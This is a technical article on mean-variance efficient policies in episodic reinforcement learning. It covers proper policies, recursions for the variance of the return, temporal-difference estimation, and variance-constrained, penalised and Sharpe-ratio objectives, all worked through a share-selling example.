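# Mean-variance efficient policies in episodic reinforcement learning

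## Episodic tasks and the trade-off between mean and variance

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to collect reward from an environment that responds partly at random. The usual aim is the highest average reward. But two policies, or ways of behaving, can have the same average and still differ greatly in variance, which measures how far single results stray from that average. This difference may matter to the people affected by the results. A policy is mean-variance efficient if no other available policy has a higher average without more variance, or less variance without a lower average. The idea comes from investment theory, specifically Harry Markowitz's *Portfolio Selection* (1952), and researchers have since applied it to agents that repeat a task in separate runs, called episodes.

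### States, actions, rewards and the return

The standard model of such a task is the Markov decision process. At each step the environment is in some state, and the agent takes one of the actions available there. The agent then receives a numerical reward, and the environment moves to a new state. The new state may be random, but its probabilities depend only on the current state and action, a restriction called the Markov property. A policy is a rule that assigns an action, or a probability for each possible action, to every state. A history-dependent policy may also use earlier events, which matters for variance. One run from a start state to a terminal state is an episode, or trajectory, and the total reward collected in it is the return, R. This differs from the meaning in finance, where a return is the gain on an investment.

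Suppose an agent has to sell three lots of shares within three trading periods. The state consists of the period, the current price and the number of lots left, and the action is how many lots to sell now. The price starts at 20 and rises or falls by 5 between periods, each with probability one half. Selling n lots in one period temporarily lowers the price, so each lot fetches the price minus n. The reward is the money received, the episode ends after the third period, and the return R is the total proceeds. Suppose the policy is to sell one lot per period. If the price rises twice, the rewards are 19, 24 and 29, and R is 72. If it falls twice, the rewards are 19, 14 and 9, and R is 42, even though the agent acts the same way in both episodes.

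### Why the episode has to end

The return is a plain sum, so a reward at step 500 counts as much as a reward at step 1. This sum can cause problems if the episode never ends. *Stochastic shortest path problems*, a set of lecture notes, illustrates this with two states, each with a link to the other and an exit to the terminal state at a cost of 1. (A cost is a negative reward.) A policy could alternate between the two states and never exit. If every crossing has a positive cost, the total cost grows without limit. If crossings cost nothing, the total cost is zero, which is less than the cost of exiting, so an agent that minimises cost will never finish the task. If crossing one way gives a reward of 1 and crossing back costs 1, the running total of rewards alternates between 1 and 0 and never converges.

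An agent that dislikes variation has a further reason to choose the free loop, since its return is zero with complete certainty.

Theorists use the notion of a proper policy to exclude policies that may never finish an episode. Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis, in *An Analysis of Stochastic Shortest Path Problems*, call a policy proper if it reaches the terminal state with probability 1 from every starting state, and improper otherwise. To minimise expected cost, they need only assume that a proper policy exists and that each improper policy has infinite cost from at least one state, which rules it out as optimal. Without the second condition, an improper policy may be optimal, as Bertsekas and Yu (2013) note in *Stochastic Shortest Path Problems Under Weak Conditions*. Work on mean and variance usually makes the stronger assumption that all policies are proper. Kato, Nakagawa and colleagues (2021),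 for example, do so in *Mean-Variance Efficient Reinforcement Learning by Expected Quadratic Utility Maximization* whenever they leave rewards undiscounted.

In a task with n non-terminal states, a proper policy has some chance of finishing within n steps from any of them. Let ρ < 1 be the largest probability, over all starting states, that the episode is still running after n steps. The probability that it is still running after kn steps is then at most ρᵏ, so the expected length of an episode is at most n/(1 − ρ). If single rewards are bounded, the mean of R is therefore finite. The variance is finite too, because the probability of a long episode falls geometrically with its length.

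A proper policy's return has finite variance, but that variance can be large. Suppose that every step in the two-state task gives a reward of −1 and that the policy exits with probability p at each step. The return is then minus the number of steps, which has mean 1/p and variance (1 − p)/p². The mean and variance of the number of steps are both 2 at p = 1/2, but they are 10 and 90 at p = 1/10, and 100 and 9,900 at p = 1/100. The policy is proper for every p > 0, but as p approaches 0, the variance of the return grows much faster than the size of its mean.

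Discounting and a fixed time horizon are two common ways to avoid the question. Discounting multiplies each later reward by a further factor below 1, so that even an endless sum stays finite. This changes the quantity being measured, and late rewards hardly count towards it. With a fixed horizon, as in Xia and Yu's *Mean-Variance Optimization and Algorithm for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes* (2025), every episode lasts exactly T steps. This is a special case of the episodic task in which the state includes the step number and every state with step number T is terminal. The episode then ends whatever the agent does, so every policy is proper. The share-selling task has this form, with three periods.

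### Mean, variance and second moment

Fix one policy and one starting state, and let the agent run many episodes. The mean of the return, E[R], is its average over all possible episodes, each weighted by its probability. The variance is the average squared distance from that mean, Var(R) = E[(R − E[R])²]. The second moment is the average of the squared return, E[R²]. Multiplying out the square in the definition of the variance gives E[R²] − 2E[R]·E[R] + (E[R])², and hence

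Var(R) = E[R²] − (E[R])².

The second moment of the return is its variance plus the square of its mean. In the selling task, one policy sells two lots immediately and the third in the next period. The first two lots bring in 2 × 18 = 36. The third brings in 24 if the price has risen and 14 if it has fallen, so the return is 60 or 50 with equal probability. The mean is 55, each return differs from it by 5, and the variance is 25. The second moment is (3,600 + 2,500)/2 = 3,050, which equals 25 + 55². For tasks with more than a handful of outcomes, listing every episode is impractical, so the calculation has to be done state by state.

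### Dominance and the efficient frontier

When policies are judged on both mean and variance, it is not always clear which of two policies is better. *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets* (2026) gives the general definition of dominance for policies with several objectives, in which one list of scores dominates another if it is at least as good on every entry and strictly better on at least one. For mean and variance, a policy dominates another if its mean is no lower, its variance is no higher, and at least one of the two is strictly better. A policy is efficient if no available policy dominates it. The efficient frontier is the set of mean and variance pairs that efficient policies achieve.

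The definition of an efficient policy carries over from problems with several objectives, but the usual methods for solving those problems do not apply to mean and variance. In those problems, each objective is the expected total of its own reward signal, whereas no fixed reward per step has an expected total equal to the variance of the return under every policy.

Four policies for the selling task show how dominance works. Each one fixes the sales in advance and ignores the price.

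| Lots sold in periods 1, 2, 3 | Possible returns (equally likely) | Mean | Variance | Second moment | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 0, 0 | 51 | 51 | 0 | 2,601 | efficient |
| 2, 1, 0 | 50, 60 | 55 | 25 | 3,050 | efficient |
| 1, 1, 1 | 42, 52, 62, 72 | 57 | 125 | 3,374 | efficient |
| 2, 0, 1 | 45, 55, 55, 65 | 55 | 50 | 3,075 | dominated by 2, 1, 0 |

Selling the last lot one period later, as in (2, 0, 1), gives the same mean as (2, 1, 0) but twice the variance, so that schedule is dominated. Of the ten ways to divide three lots over three periods, the six missing from the table are also dominated, which leaves three points on the frontier for fixed schedules. Moving from selling everything at once to (2, 1, 0) raises the mean by 4 and the variance by 25. Moving from there to one lot per period raises the mean by only 2 more and the variance by another 100.

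### Why anyone would accept a lower average

Selling one lot per period has the highest mean, but it brings in less than 48 in a quarter of all episodes. A seller who must pay a debt of 48 at the end of the day may therefore prefer the schedule 2, 1, 0, which always brings in at least 50. A seller who owes 51 will want to sell everything at once. Traders with large holdings face the same problem, because selling slowly reduces their effect on the price but gives the price more time to move. Almgren and Chriss, in *Optimal execution of portfolio transactions*, describe the efficient frontier as the set of selling strategies with the lowest expected cost for a given level of uncertainty, and construct it explicitly for a model with linear costs.

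Wind power producers in liberalised electricity markets must bid in advance, and may then have more or less energy than they committed to deliver. *Principal wind turbines for a conditional portfolio approach to wind farms* (2014) therefore treats a wind farm much as Markowitz treated a portfolio, with power output in place of financial gain. Adding a battery gives the operator a decision at each step, but does not by itself create a trade-off between mean and variance. In the wind farm of *Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes with Combined Metrics of Mean and Variance* (2020), all the power must go either to the battery or to the grid, so the operator can reduce fluctuations in output but cannot change its long-run average. In the connected microgrids of *Policy Optimization and Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Mean-variance Team Stochastic Games* (2025), the operator may also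 throw power away, which creates a trade-off because discarding a surplus can steady the supply but reduces revenue. The 2020 and 2025 models both measure how much the power varies from step to step over an endless run, not the variance of an episode's total.

### From portfolios to policies

Markowitz rejected the rule that an investor should maximise expected return, because it puts all the money into the security with the highest expected return and never favours spreading it over several. He proposed to treat expected return as desirable and variance as undesirable, and called a portfolio efficient if no other portfolio has less variance with at least the same expected return, or more expected return with no more variance. His efficient portfolios were nearly always diversified, though diversification depends on more than the number of securities. In his example, sixty railway stocks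 are less diversified than a portfolio of the same value divided among railways, utilities, mines and manufacturers, because firms in one industry tend to do badly at the same time.

Similarly, an early event in an episode can affect many later rewards. In the selling task with one lot per period, the second reward has a variance of 25 and the third a variance of 50, but the return has a variance of 125, more than their sum of 75, because a fall in the price after the first period lowers both later rewards.

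Unlike Markowitz's investor, who decides once, a policy decides again at every step. In work on Markov decision processes, variance was at first a way to break ties among policies that already had the highest mean, proposed by Mandl in 1971 and Jaquette in 1973, according to Sobel's *The Variance of Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (1982). Satia (1978), in *Mean Variance Optimality Criteria for Discounted Markov Decision Process*, used mean and variance together as the criterion. Sobel then gave a formula for the variance of the discounted total and a counterexample showing that variance lacks the property on which the usual step-by-step improvement of policies relies. Tamar, Di Castro and Mannor (2012), in *Policy Gradients with Variance Related Risk Criteria*, derived learning algorithms for undiscounted episodes. More recently, *Nonparametric Variance-Penalized Actor-Critic* (2026)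 bases its learning method on the mean of the return minus a multiple of its variance.

The frontier excludes policies such as 2, 0, 1, but it does not determine which of the remaining policies is best. The seller who owes 48 and the seller who owes 51 want different points on it, so the problem must also specify a preference, as a limit on the variance, a penalty for it or a target for the return. In most tasks, there are also far too many policies to list in a table, and the agent can learn about the probabilities only from the episodes it has run. The problem is to train an agent to reach a chosen point on the frontier under these conditions.

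## What the variance of the return measures and how to calculate it

Placing a policy on the frontier requires the variance of its return as well as the mean. Variance measures how widely returns spread around the mean, not how hard they are to predict. A gamble that pays 0 or 1 with equal chance is as hard to predict as one that pays 0 or 100, but the first has a variance of 0.25 and the second a variance of 2,500. Variance is in squared units of reward, so multiplying every reward by 100 multiplies the variance by 10,000. In the selling task, selling one lot per period gives a mean of 57 and a variance of 125 if prices are in dollars, or a mean of 5,700 and a variance of 1,250,000 if they are in cents. The standard deviation, the square root of the variance, is in the same units as the reward, here about 11 dollars.

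The return can vary because the environment moves between states at random, as when the share price rises or falls, because a state pays a random reward, or because the policy chooses its actions at random. Suppose the seller tosses a coin to choose between selling everything at once, which brings in 51, and the schedule 2, 1, 0, which brings in 50 or 60. The mean is then 53 and the variance 16.5. The two schedules have variances of 0 and 25, which average 12.5. The remaining 4 is the variance of the expected proceeds, which are 51 or 55 depending on the toss.

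### One variance, three different risks

If the return has a normal distribution, its mean and variance determine all its probabilities. Otherwise, returns with the same mean and variance can have very different distributions. For example, the three returns below all have mean 0 and variance 1.

| Return | Chance of a loss | Largest loss | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 or −1, equally likely | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
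| −10 with probability 1/101, otherwise +0.1 | 1/101 | 10 | 0.1 |
| +10 with probability 1/101, otherwise −0.1 | 100/101 | 0.1 | 10 |

For the second return, the mean is (−10 + 100 × 0.1)/101 = 0 and the variance is (100 + 100 × 0.01)/101 = 1. The third return has the same values with opposite signs, so its mean and variance are also 0 and 1. An agent that considers only mean and variance therefore has no reason to prefer any of the three, but a person with savings of 5 has reason to avoid the second, since it is the only one that can ruin them. Equal deviations above and below the mean contribute equally to the variance, which is one reason some researchers prefer other measures of risk.

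### Randomness in the task and ignorance of the task

Tamar and colleagues distinguish inherent uncertainty, which comes from random rewards and transitions, from parametric uncertainty, which comes from imperfect knowledge of the task. The variance of the return measures only inherent uncertainty. Suppose one machine pays 0 or 100 on the toss of a fair coin, while another always pays the same amount, but the agent does not know whether that amount is 0 or 100. Before the first play, the agent is equally unsure what either machine will pay. The first machine's payout has a variance of 2,500 no matter how often the agent plays it. The second machine's payout has a variance of 0 even before the first play reveals the amount.

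Recent papers often call inherent uncertainty aleatoric and parametric uncertainty epistemic. *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay* (2025) shows how the two add up when an agent learns a value from random targets. If the agent's estimate is 8 and the target is 0 or 20 with equal chance, the expected squared gap between them is (64 + 144)/2 = 104. Of this, 100 is the variance of the target, which more data cannot reduce, and 4 is the squared distance from the estimate to the true mean of 10, which more data can remove.

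The distinction between inherent and epistemic variance matters when an agent decides what to try next. *Variational Uncertainty Decomposition for In-Context Learning* (2025) tests it on bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs. If the best option succeeds more than half the time, its payoff has the lowest inherent variance. An exploration rule that favours high total variance will therefore choose worse options more often, whereas a rule based on epistemic variance favours options on which more data would help.

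Some methods for risk-averse learning mix the variance of the return with the agent's uncertainty about what it has learned. *Learning the Variance of the Reward-To-Go*, a 2016 paper by Tamar, Di Castro and Mannor, mentions a Bayesian method by Engel and others whose variance combines random transitions with uncertainty about the model. *Nonparametric Variance-Penalized Actor-Critic* replaces the return variance entirely with uncertainty about the agent's estimates. One version keeps several tables of value estimates, updates each on a random half of the transitions, and uses the spread between the tables as the variance penalty. If a state always leads to the same next state, where a large gamble follows, the return has a high variance from both states. But in the first state, all the tables move towards the same target, the estimated value of the second, so with shrinking learning steps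 their estimates converge and the penalty vanishes. The paper's convergence proof requires only that the penalty stay bounded, not that it approach the return variance. Another version, which measures how much the estimates have moved during learning, cut the standard deviation of episode returns by 63% in a case study of superconductor manufacturing. Penalizing this uncertainty can evidently help in training, even though it does not estimate the variance of the return.

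### Recursions for the mean, second moment and variance

For a fixed policy and a non-terminal state x, let r(x) be the reward in x and P(y|x) the probability that the next state is y. Let J(x), M(x) and V(x) be the mean, second moment and variance of the return collected from x until the episode ends. All three are zero in the terminal state.

The return from x is the reward r(x) plus the return from the next state. The mean of that later part is

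F(x) = Σ P(y|x) J(y),

where the sum runs over the possible next states y. Hence

J(x) = r(x) + F(x).

For the second moment, let R′ be the return from the next state onwards. The squared return from x is (r(x) + R′)² = r(x)² + 2r(x)R′ + R′². Averaging each term gives

M(x) = r(x)² + 2r(x)F(x) + Σ P(y|x) M(y).

To get the variance, replace M by V + J² on both sides. The left side becomes V(x) + J(x)², and J(x)² is r(x)² + 2r(x)F(x) + F(x)². The terms with r(x) cancel, leaving

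V(x) = D(x) + Σ P(y|x) V(y), with D(x) = Σ P(y|x) J(y)² − F(x)².

Tamar and colleagues showed that, in episodic tasks, the variance of the return from a state x is D(x) plus the average variance of the return from the next state y. D(x) is the variance of J(y), the mean return from y, when y is random. It measures how much the expected return varies with the outcome of a single transition.

For the policy that sells one lot per period, the calculation runs backwards from the last period.

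| Period and price | Reward | J | M | One-step spread D | V | Expected visits per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, at 30 | 29 | 29 | 841 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |
| 3, at 20 | 19 | 19 | 361 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 3, at 10 | 9 | 9 | 81 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |
| 2, at 25 | 24 | 48 | 2,329 | 25 | 25 | 1/2 |
| 2, at 15 | 14 | 28 | 809 | 25 | 25 | 1/2 |
| 1, at 20 | 19 | 57 | 3,374 | 100 | 125 | 1 |

The first price movement contributes 100 to the variance and the second only 25. After the first movement, the seller still has two lots to sell, and the expected proceeds from then on are either 48 or 28, a difference of 20. After the second, one lot is left, and the two possible values differ by 10.

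If the reward is random or depends on the action, D(x) is the variance of the sum of the reward and J(y), so it covers all three sources of spread. The middle term of the second moment then becomes twice the average of reward times future value, which generally differs from twice the product of their averages. *A Finite-Sample Analysis of an Actor-Critic Algorithm for Mean-Variance Optimization* (Sangadi, L.A. and Jagannathan, 2024) gives the correct formula state by state, but its matrix version multiplies the averages. For the seller who tosses a coin, the matrix version would give a variance of 159 instead of 16.5. The two versions agree if the policy is deterministic.

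### Why a proper policy makes the equations solvable

A task with loops has no last period to start from, so one has to solve the equations for all states together. Let P′ be the matrix of transition probabilities between non-terminal states, and I the identity matrix. The equation for the mean becomes (I − P′)J = r, and the equation for the variance becomes (I − P′)V = D. Each has exactly one solution if I − P′ has an inverse.

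If the policy is proper, I − P′ has an inverse. Each row of P′ᵏ sums to the probability that an episode started in that state is still running after k steps. This probability shrinks geometrically, so the sum I + P′ + P′² + … converges to the inverse of I − P′. The entry of the inverse for states x and y is the expected number of visits to y in an episode that starts in x. The return variance is therefore the sum, over all states, of the expected number of visits times the one-step spread. In the selling task this is 1 × 100 + ½ × 25 + ½ × 25 = 125.

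The second moment M needs no separate argument. Tamar, Di Castro and Mannor (2013) observe in *Policy Evaluation with Variance Related Risk Criteria in Markov Decision Processes* that M is the ordinary value function of a task with the same transitions and the reward r(x)² + 2r(x)F(x). Changing the rewards does not affect whether the policy is proper.

If a policy is not proper, the equations may have infinitely many solutions or none. For example, one policy in the two-state task keeps crossing between the states and never exits. If each crossing gives a reward of 0, the equations for the mean are J(1) = J(2) and J(2) = J(1), which hold for any two equal values. If each crossing gives a reward of −1, they are J(1) = J(2) − 1 and J(2) = J(1) − 1, which no pair of values satisfies.

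### Episodes of random length

The recursions also give the mean and variance of the two-state task with exit probability p. Its two states are alike, so one non-terminal state is enough. Suppose every step gives a reward of k. The mean satisfies J = k + (1 − p)J, so J = k/p. The second moment satisfies

M = k² + 2k(1 − p)(k/p) + (1 − p)M,

which gives M = k²(2 − p)/p². Subtracting J² leaves

V = k²(1 − p)/p².

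With k = 1 and p = 0.1, the second moment is 190, and subtracting the squared mean of 100 gives a variance of 90. The expected sum of the one-step variances is also 90. After each step, the expected remaining return is 10 with probability 0.9 and 0 with probability 0.1, which has a variance of 9, and the agent visits the state 10 times on average.

The rewards in this task are all identical, so the variance comes entirely from the number of steps. This has a consequence for anyone who designs rewards. Adding a constant c to the reward at every step adds cT to the return, where T is the length of the episode. The new variance is

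Var(R + cT) = Var(R) + 2c Cov(R, T) + c² Var(T).

The covariance Cov(R, T) is positive if longer episodes tend to have higher returns. If every episode has the same length, the last two terms are zero and the constant changes only the mean. For example, paying the seller an extra 10 per period raises the mean by 30 and leaves the variance at 125. If the episode length is random, the constant may raise or lower the variance. In the one-state task with p = 0.1, adding 1 to a reward of 1 raises the variance from 90 to 360, and subtracting 1 lowers it to zero.

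Adding a constant to every reward can also remove a difference between policies. Suppose a robot receives a reward of −1 per step until it reaches its goal. One policy always takes 10 steps, and another reaches the goal with probability 0.1 at each step. Both have a mean return of −10, but their variances are 0 and 90, so the first dominates the second. If the designer adds 1 to every reward, both policies have a return of exactly 0 in every episode. Because the variance reflects only what the reward includes, it no longer reflects variation in how long the robot takes.

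### The discounted version

Sobel's 1982 formula is for discounted returns. With a discount factor γ, the mean satisfies J(x) = r(x) + γF(x). Multiplying a random quantity by γ multiplies its variance by γ², so the variance recursion becomes

V(x) = γ²[D(x) + Σ P(y|x) V(y)].

Sobel's equation for the mean has the matrix I − γP, where P is the full transition matrix, and his equation for the variance has I − γ²P. Xia (2017) derives the second matrix step by step in *Mean-Variance Optimization of Discrete Time Discounted Markov Decision Processes*. Tamar and colleagues remark that Sobel's equations have I − γP where theirs have I − P′, which is correct only for the mean. Since γ is below 1, both of Sobel's matrices have an inverse for every policy, so he did not need to assume properness.

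Discounting may change the variance far more than the mean. In the one-state task with k = 1 and p = 0.1, a discount of γ = 0.9 reduces the mean from 10 to about 5.3 and the variance from 90 to about 7.5. Long episodes produce most of the variance, and most of the rewards in those episodes now add little to the return.

### Learning the variance from data

When the transition probabilities are unknown, the agent can estimate the variance by running many episodes from a state and computing the variance of the observed returns. Statisticians call this approach Monte Carlo. It is simple, but it requires many episodes from every state of interest. Temporal-difference learning instead updates its estimates after single steps and uses the current estimate for the next state as a stand-in for the rest of the episode. Suppose the agent moves from x to y and receives the reward r. With α a small step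 size, it then makes the updates

J(x) ← J(x) + α[r + J(y) − J(x)],

M(x) ← M(x) + α[r² + 2rJ(y) + M(y) − M(x)],

and estimates the variance as M(x) − J(x)². In the first period of the selling task, the target for M is 361 + 2 × 19 × 48 + 2,329 = 4,514 if the price rises and 361 + 2 × 19 × 28 + 809 = 2,234 if it falls. The average of the two is the correct second moment, 3,374.

Tamar and colleagues proposed this joint estimation of J and M in 2013. They did not learn V from its own recursion because D(x) contains the square of an average over next states. A single observed transition gives only one next state, and the spread of one number is always zero. The equations for J and M are linear, so the standard theory of temporal-difference learning applies. This matters in tasks with too many states for a table, where the method represents J and M as weighted sums of a few features of the state.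 They proved that the weights converge with probability 1 if the policy is proper, the features are linearly independent and the agent has some chance of visiting every state.

They tested the method in a simulated pinball maze, where a ball has to reach a target between obstacles while random noise disturbs its velocity. The reward is −1 per step, so the return variance is the variance of the time to reach the target. The learning method used 3,000 episodes, while the Monte Carlo estimate of the standard deviation, made for comparison, used 500 episodes from each of 2,500 starting points, or 1,250,000 in all. Both estimates showed a risky area before the first turn, where the standard deviation was higher than at the point farthest from the target. The mean alone would not reveal this area, because it was roughly proportional to the distance from the target.

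In 2016 Tamar and colleagues applied the method to a put option, a contract that gives its owner the right to sell an asset at a fixed price before a deadline. They found that states with nearly the same mean return could have very different variances, depending on whether the next price movement would lead the policy to exercise the option. With few episodes, temporal-difference learning was much more accurate than Monte Carlo. Its advantage shrank with more data because the chosen features could not represent the true variance exactly.

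The indirect method can produce a negative variance because the estimate of M can be less than J². Tamar and colleagues approximated J by a straight line and M by a parabola in a chain of 30 states with a reward of −1 per step, and the resulting variance was negative in the last two states. Rather than set negative values to zero, which discards information, they required M to be at least J² in selected states. The constraint made the estimates positive in this example, but they note that it may increase the error elsewhere.

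Sherstan, Ashley and colleagues, in *Comparing Direct and Indirect Temporal-Difference Methods*, avoid the second moment. Their method first computes the temporal-difference error of the mean, δ = r + J(y) − J(x), and then treats δ² as the reward in a second learning problem whose discount is γ²:

V(x) ← V(x) + α[δ² + γ²V(y) − V(x)].

In the undiscounted selling task, the first price movement gives an error of +10 or −10, so δ² is 100, which matches the one-step spread in the table. The method works because the return's deviation from its mean is δ plus the discounted deviation at the next step. The later deviation averages zero whatever the first step was, so the cross term in the square averages zero too. The derivation also covers random rewards. Sato and others (2001) had already used the simplest form of this update.

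Sherstan and colleagues compared the direct and indirect methods on small tasks. On a chain of four states, the two performed similarly with equal step sizes. When J learned ten times faster than M, the indirect estimate first fell well below zero, because M lagged behind J², while the direct estimate rose smoothly to the correct value. When the researchers added errors to J, the indirect estimates were closer to the truth on average but varied so much that their mean squared error was larger. The direct method also did far better on a 30-state chain. The direct method's learning targets are smaller, since a squared distance from the mean is on average no larger than a squared return. The gap should be widest in tasks with very large returns, such as a helicopter simulation that gives a penalty of a million for a crash, though the researchers did not test one.

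### How much data the estimate needs

Estimates of J, M and V vary with the episodes the agent happened to see. This variance is distinct from the variance of the return, and it shrinks as data accumulate. For estimates of the mean, *On the Variance of Temporal Difference Learning and its Reduction* (Pan and Schölkopf, 2026) shows that temporal-difference estimates asymptotically vary no more than Monte Carlo estimates, partly because temporal-difference learning in effect pools information from more independent episodes.

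Thoppe, L.A. and Bhat (2023), in *Risk Estimation in a Markov Cost Process*, proved that any method needs at least on the order of 1/ε² samples to estimate the return variance to an accuracy of ε, and gave a method that comes close to this limit. Sangadi and colleagues provided the first such bounds for temporal-difference learning of J and M with features, showing that the mean squared error falls in proportion to 1/t after t updates. Adding a regularisation term, which keeps the weights small, allows a step size that does not depend on unknown properties of the task.

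*Near-Minimax-Optimal Rates for Asynchronous TD Learning with Markovian Data* (Peng, 2026) gives the sharpest recent result for tasks whose states fit in a table and whose rewards lie between 0 and 1. The agent updates J and M after every step of one long run. Let H = 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 for γ = 0.9, and let μ be the share of time the agent spends in its least visited state. Ignoring logarithmic factors, H⁵/(με²) steps, plus a term for the time needed to reach rarely visited states, are enough to estimate the variance in every state to within ε. For the mean, H³/(με²) steps are enough. The extra factor H² arises largely because the mean can be as large as H and the variance as large as H²/4. Relative to these maxima, the leading errors shrink at the same rate. The data can also come from a different policy, but the required number of steps then grows in proportion to the largest ratio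 between the two policies' probabilities for the same action.

The bounds by Thoppe, Sangadi and Peng all concern discounted returns. Peng's step counts grow without limit as γ approaches 1, so they do not apply to undiscounted episodes. Tamar and colleagues prove convergence for undiscounted episodes but give no rate.

An agent can also learn the probabilities of all possible returns and calculate the variance from them. Peng, Jin and colleagues (2025) found in *Finite Sample Analysis of Distributional TD Learning with Linear Function Approximation* that learning the distribution of discounted returns takes about as many samples as learning their mean alone. Unlike the variance, the full distribution would distinguish a rare loss of 10 from a rare gain of 10.

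## Variance limits, variance penalties and the shape of the frontier

Even with estimates of the mean and variance, the user still has to tell the agent which point on the frontier to aim for. The agent can maximise the mean while keeping the variance at or below a limit b, minimise the variance while keeping the mean at or above a floor c, or maximise the Sharpe ratio, which is the mean divided by the standard deviation. Tamar and colleagues list all three objectives, along with the mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation. Xia and Yu instead maximise the mean minus λ times the variance.

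| Objective | Unit of the parameter | Lowest setting | Highest setting | Same choice after multiplying all rewards by 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest mean with variance ≤ b | squared reward | b = 0: the best return the agent can get with certainty, if there is one | the highest mean | b × 10,000 |
| Lowest variance with mean ≥ c | reward | the lowest variance | c equal to the highest mean: the steadiest policy with that mean | c × 100 |
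| Highest mean − λ × variance | 1/reward | λ = 0: the highest mean | the lowest variance | λ ÷ 100 |
| Highest mean ÷ standard deviation | no parameter | – | – | no change |

### What b, c and λ mean to the user

Among the fixed schedules of the selling task, a variance limit of b = 0 allows only the immediate sale of all three lots, which brings in 51 dollars. A limit of 25 also allows selling 2, 1 and 0 lots in successive periods, with a mean of 55. A limit of 125 allows selling one lot per period, which has the highest mean, 57, so raising b further changes nothing. By Chebyshev's inequality, the chance that a return lies k or more away from its mean is at most b/k². With b = 25, which allows a standard deviation of 5 dollars, the chance of a return 20 dollars or more from the mean is therefore at most 1/16.

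The floor c is in dollars, but it constrains only the average return. One lot per period satisfies a floor of 57 but earns only 42 in a quarter of all episodes. A user can also set b too low or c too high for any policy to qualify, whereas a penalty always leaves some policy to choose.

With a penalty λ, extra variance is worth accepting only if the mean rises by at least λ per unit of variance. Selling everything at once scores 51, the schedule 2, 1, 0 scores 55 − 25λ, and selling one lot per period scores 57 − 125λ. One lot per period is best for λ below 0.02, the schedule 2, 1, 0 for λ between 0.02 and 0.16, and selling everything at once for λ above 0.16. If money is measured in cents, the two thresholds are 0.0002 and 0.0016.

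A user can find a suitable λ by naming the certain amount that would be as good as a gamble. Someone who finds a sure 54 as good as the schedule 2, 1, 0, which pays 50 or 60, has 55 − 25λ = 54, so λ = 0.04. Economists often describe cautious investors with an exponential utility function, −e^(−αR), in which a larger α means more aversion to risk. If R is normally distributed, the average of this utility is −e^(−α(mean − (α/2) × variance)), so maximising it is the same as maximising the mean minus λ times the variance with λ = α/2, as Piribauer, Sankur and Baier (2022) point out in *The variance-penalized stochastic shortest path problem*.

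Researchers disagree about how easy λ is to use. *Nonparametric Variance-Penalized Actor-Critic* recommends it to manufacturers as a single transparent parameter, because engineers already think in terms of process variability. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, prefer limits to weights in general, because no simple relation connects a weight to the value the trained policy attains. Their argument holds for variance, since λ = 0.05 could lead to a variance of 25 or 2,500 depending on the task, and the user learns which only after training. An operator with a fixed tolerance for fluctuations knows b, while an investor trading their own money may have a better idea of λ.

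### The Sharpe ratio

The Sharpe ratio has no unit and no parameter to choose. *Sharpe Ratio Optimization in Markov Decision Processes* (Ma, Liu and Xia, 2025) contrasts it with a penalty weight, which may be subjective. But the ratio is undefined for a policy with zero variance, such as selling everything at once (51/0), so Tamar and colleagues have to assume that the variance of every policy stays above some positive number. Ma and colleagues first subtract from each policy's mean the largest mean that any policy attains with zero variance. In the selling task this is 51, which leaves a ratio of 4/5 = 0.8 for the schedule 2, 1, 0 and 6/11.2 = 0.54 for one lot per period.

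The ratio also changes when a constant is added to every return. Suppose the seller pays a fixed fee of 60 per episode. The schedules 2, 1, 0 and 2, 0, 1 then both have a mean of −5, with standard deviations of 5 and about 7.1. Their ratios are −1 and −0.71, so the dominated schedule 2, 0, 1 has the higher ratio, because dividing a negative mean by a larger standard deviation brings the ratio closer to zero. The fee does not affect the choice under a variance limit or a variance penalty.

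For positive means, a policy's Sharpe ratio is above s exactly when its squared mean exceeds s² times its variance. Ma and colleagues use this relation to maximize the ratio. In each round, they compute the current policy's ratio, use it to set the weight on the variance, and look for a policy with a larger squared mean minus weighted variance. The ratio rises each round until it reaches the optimum. Their method applies to continuing tasks and to the variance of single rewards, not of the return. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2018), in *A Block Coordinate Ascent Algorithm for Mean-Variance Optimization*, prefer a mean-variance objective to the Sharpe ratio, partly because the ratio tends to lead to policies with a lower mean.

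### Tossing a coin between two policies

An agent can toss a biased coin before each episode and follow one policy with probability p and another with probability 1 − p. Let their means be m₁ and m₂ and their variances v₁ and v₂. The mean and the second moment of the mixture are the weighted averages of the two policies' values. The variance also subtracts the square of the mean, and the square of an average is smaller than the average of the squares. The difference is p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₂)², so

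Var(R) = p v₁ + (1 − p) v₂ + p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₂)².

The last term is the variance that the toss adds, which is ¼ × 4² = 4 for the seller who tosses a coin. Piribauer and colleagues use the same formula for episodic tasks. They also note that a single policy can produce the same distribution of returns without an initial coin toss, by randomising at each step based on the current state and the reward collected so far.

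If m₁ is less than m₂, the variance of the mixture with mean x is

V(x) = v₁ + (x − m₁)(v₂ − v₁)/(m₂ − m₁) + (x − m₁)(m₂ − x).

Choosing at random between two policies at the start of each episode gives a mean and variance that depend on the probability of choosing each policy. If the policies have different mean returns m₁ and m₂, varying this probability traces an arc of a parabola on a graph of variance against mean. The arc lies above the straight line between the two policies, by at most (m₂ − m₁)²/4. The coefficient of the squared mean is always −1, so every such arc has the same curvature.

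Mannor and Tsitsiklis (2011), in *Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes*, explain the geometry by plotting the mean against the second moment rather than the variance. For tasks with a fixed horizon and finitely many states, actions and reward values, the achievable pairs form a polygon, and mixing two policies gives a point on the straight line between their points. Subtracting the squared mean to get the variance bends the polygon's edges into parabolas. The polygon is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points, but the set of achievable mean and variance pairs need not be.

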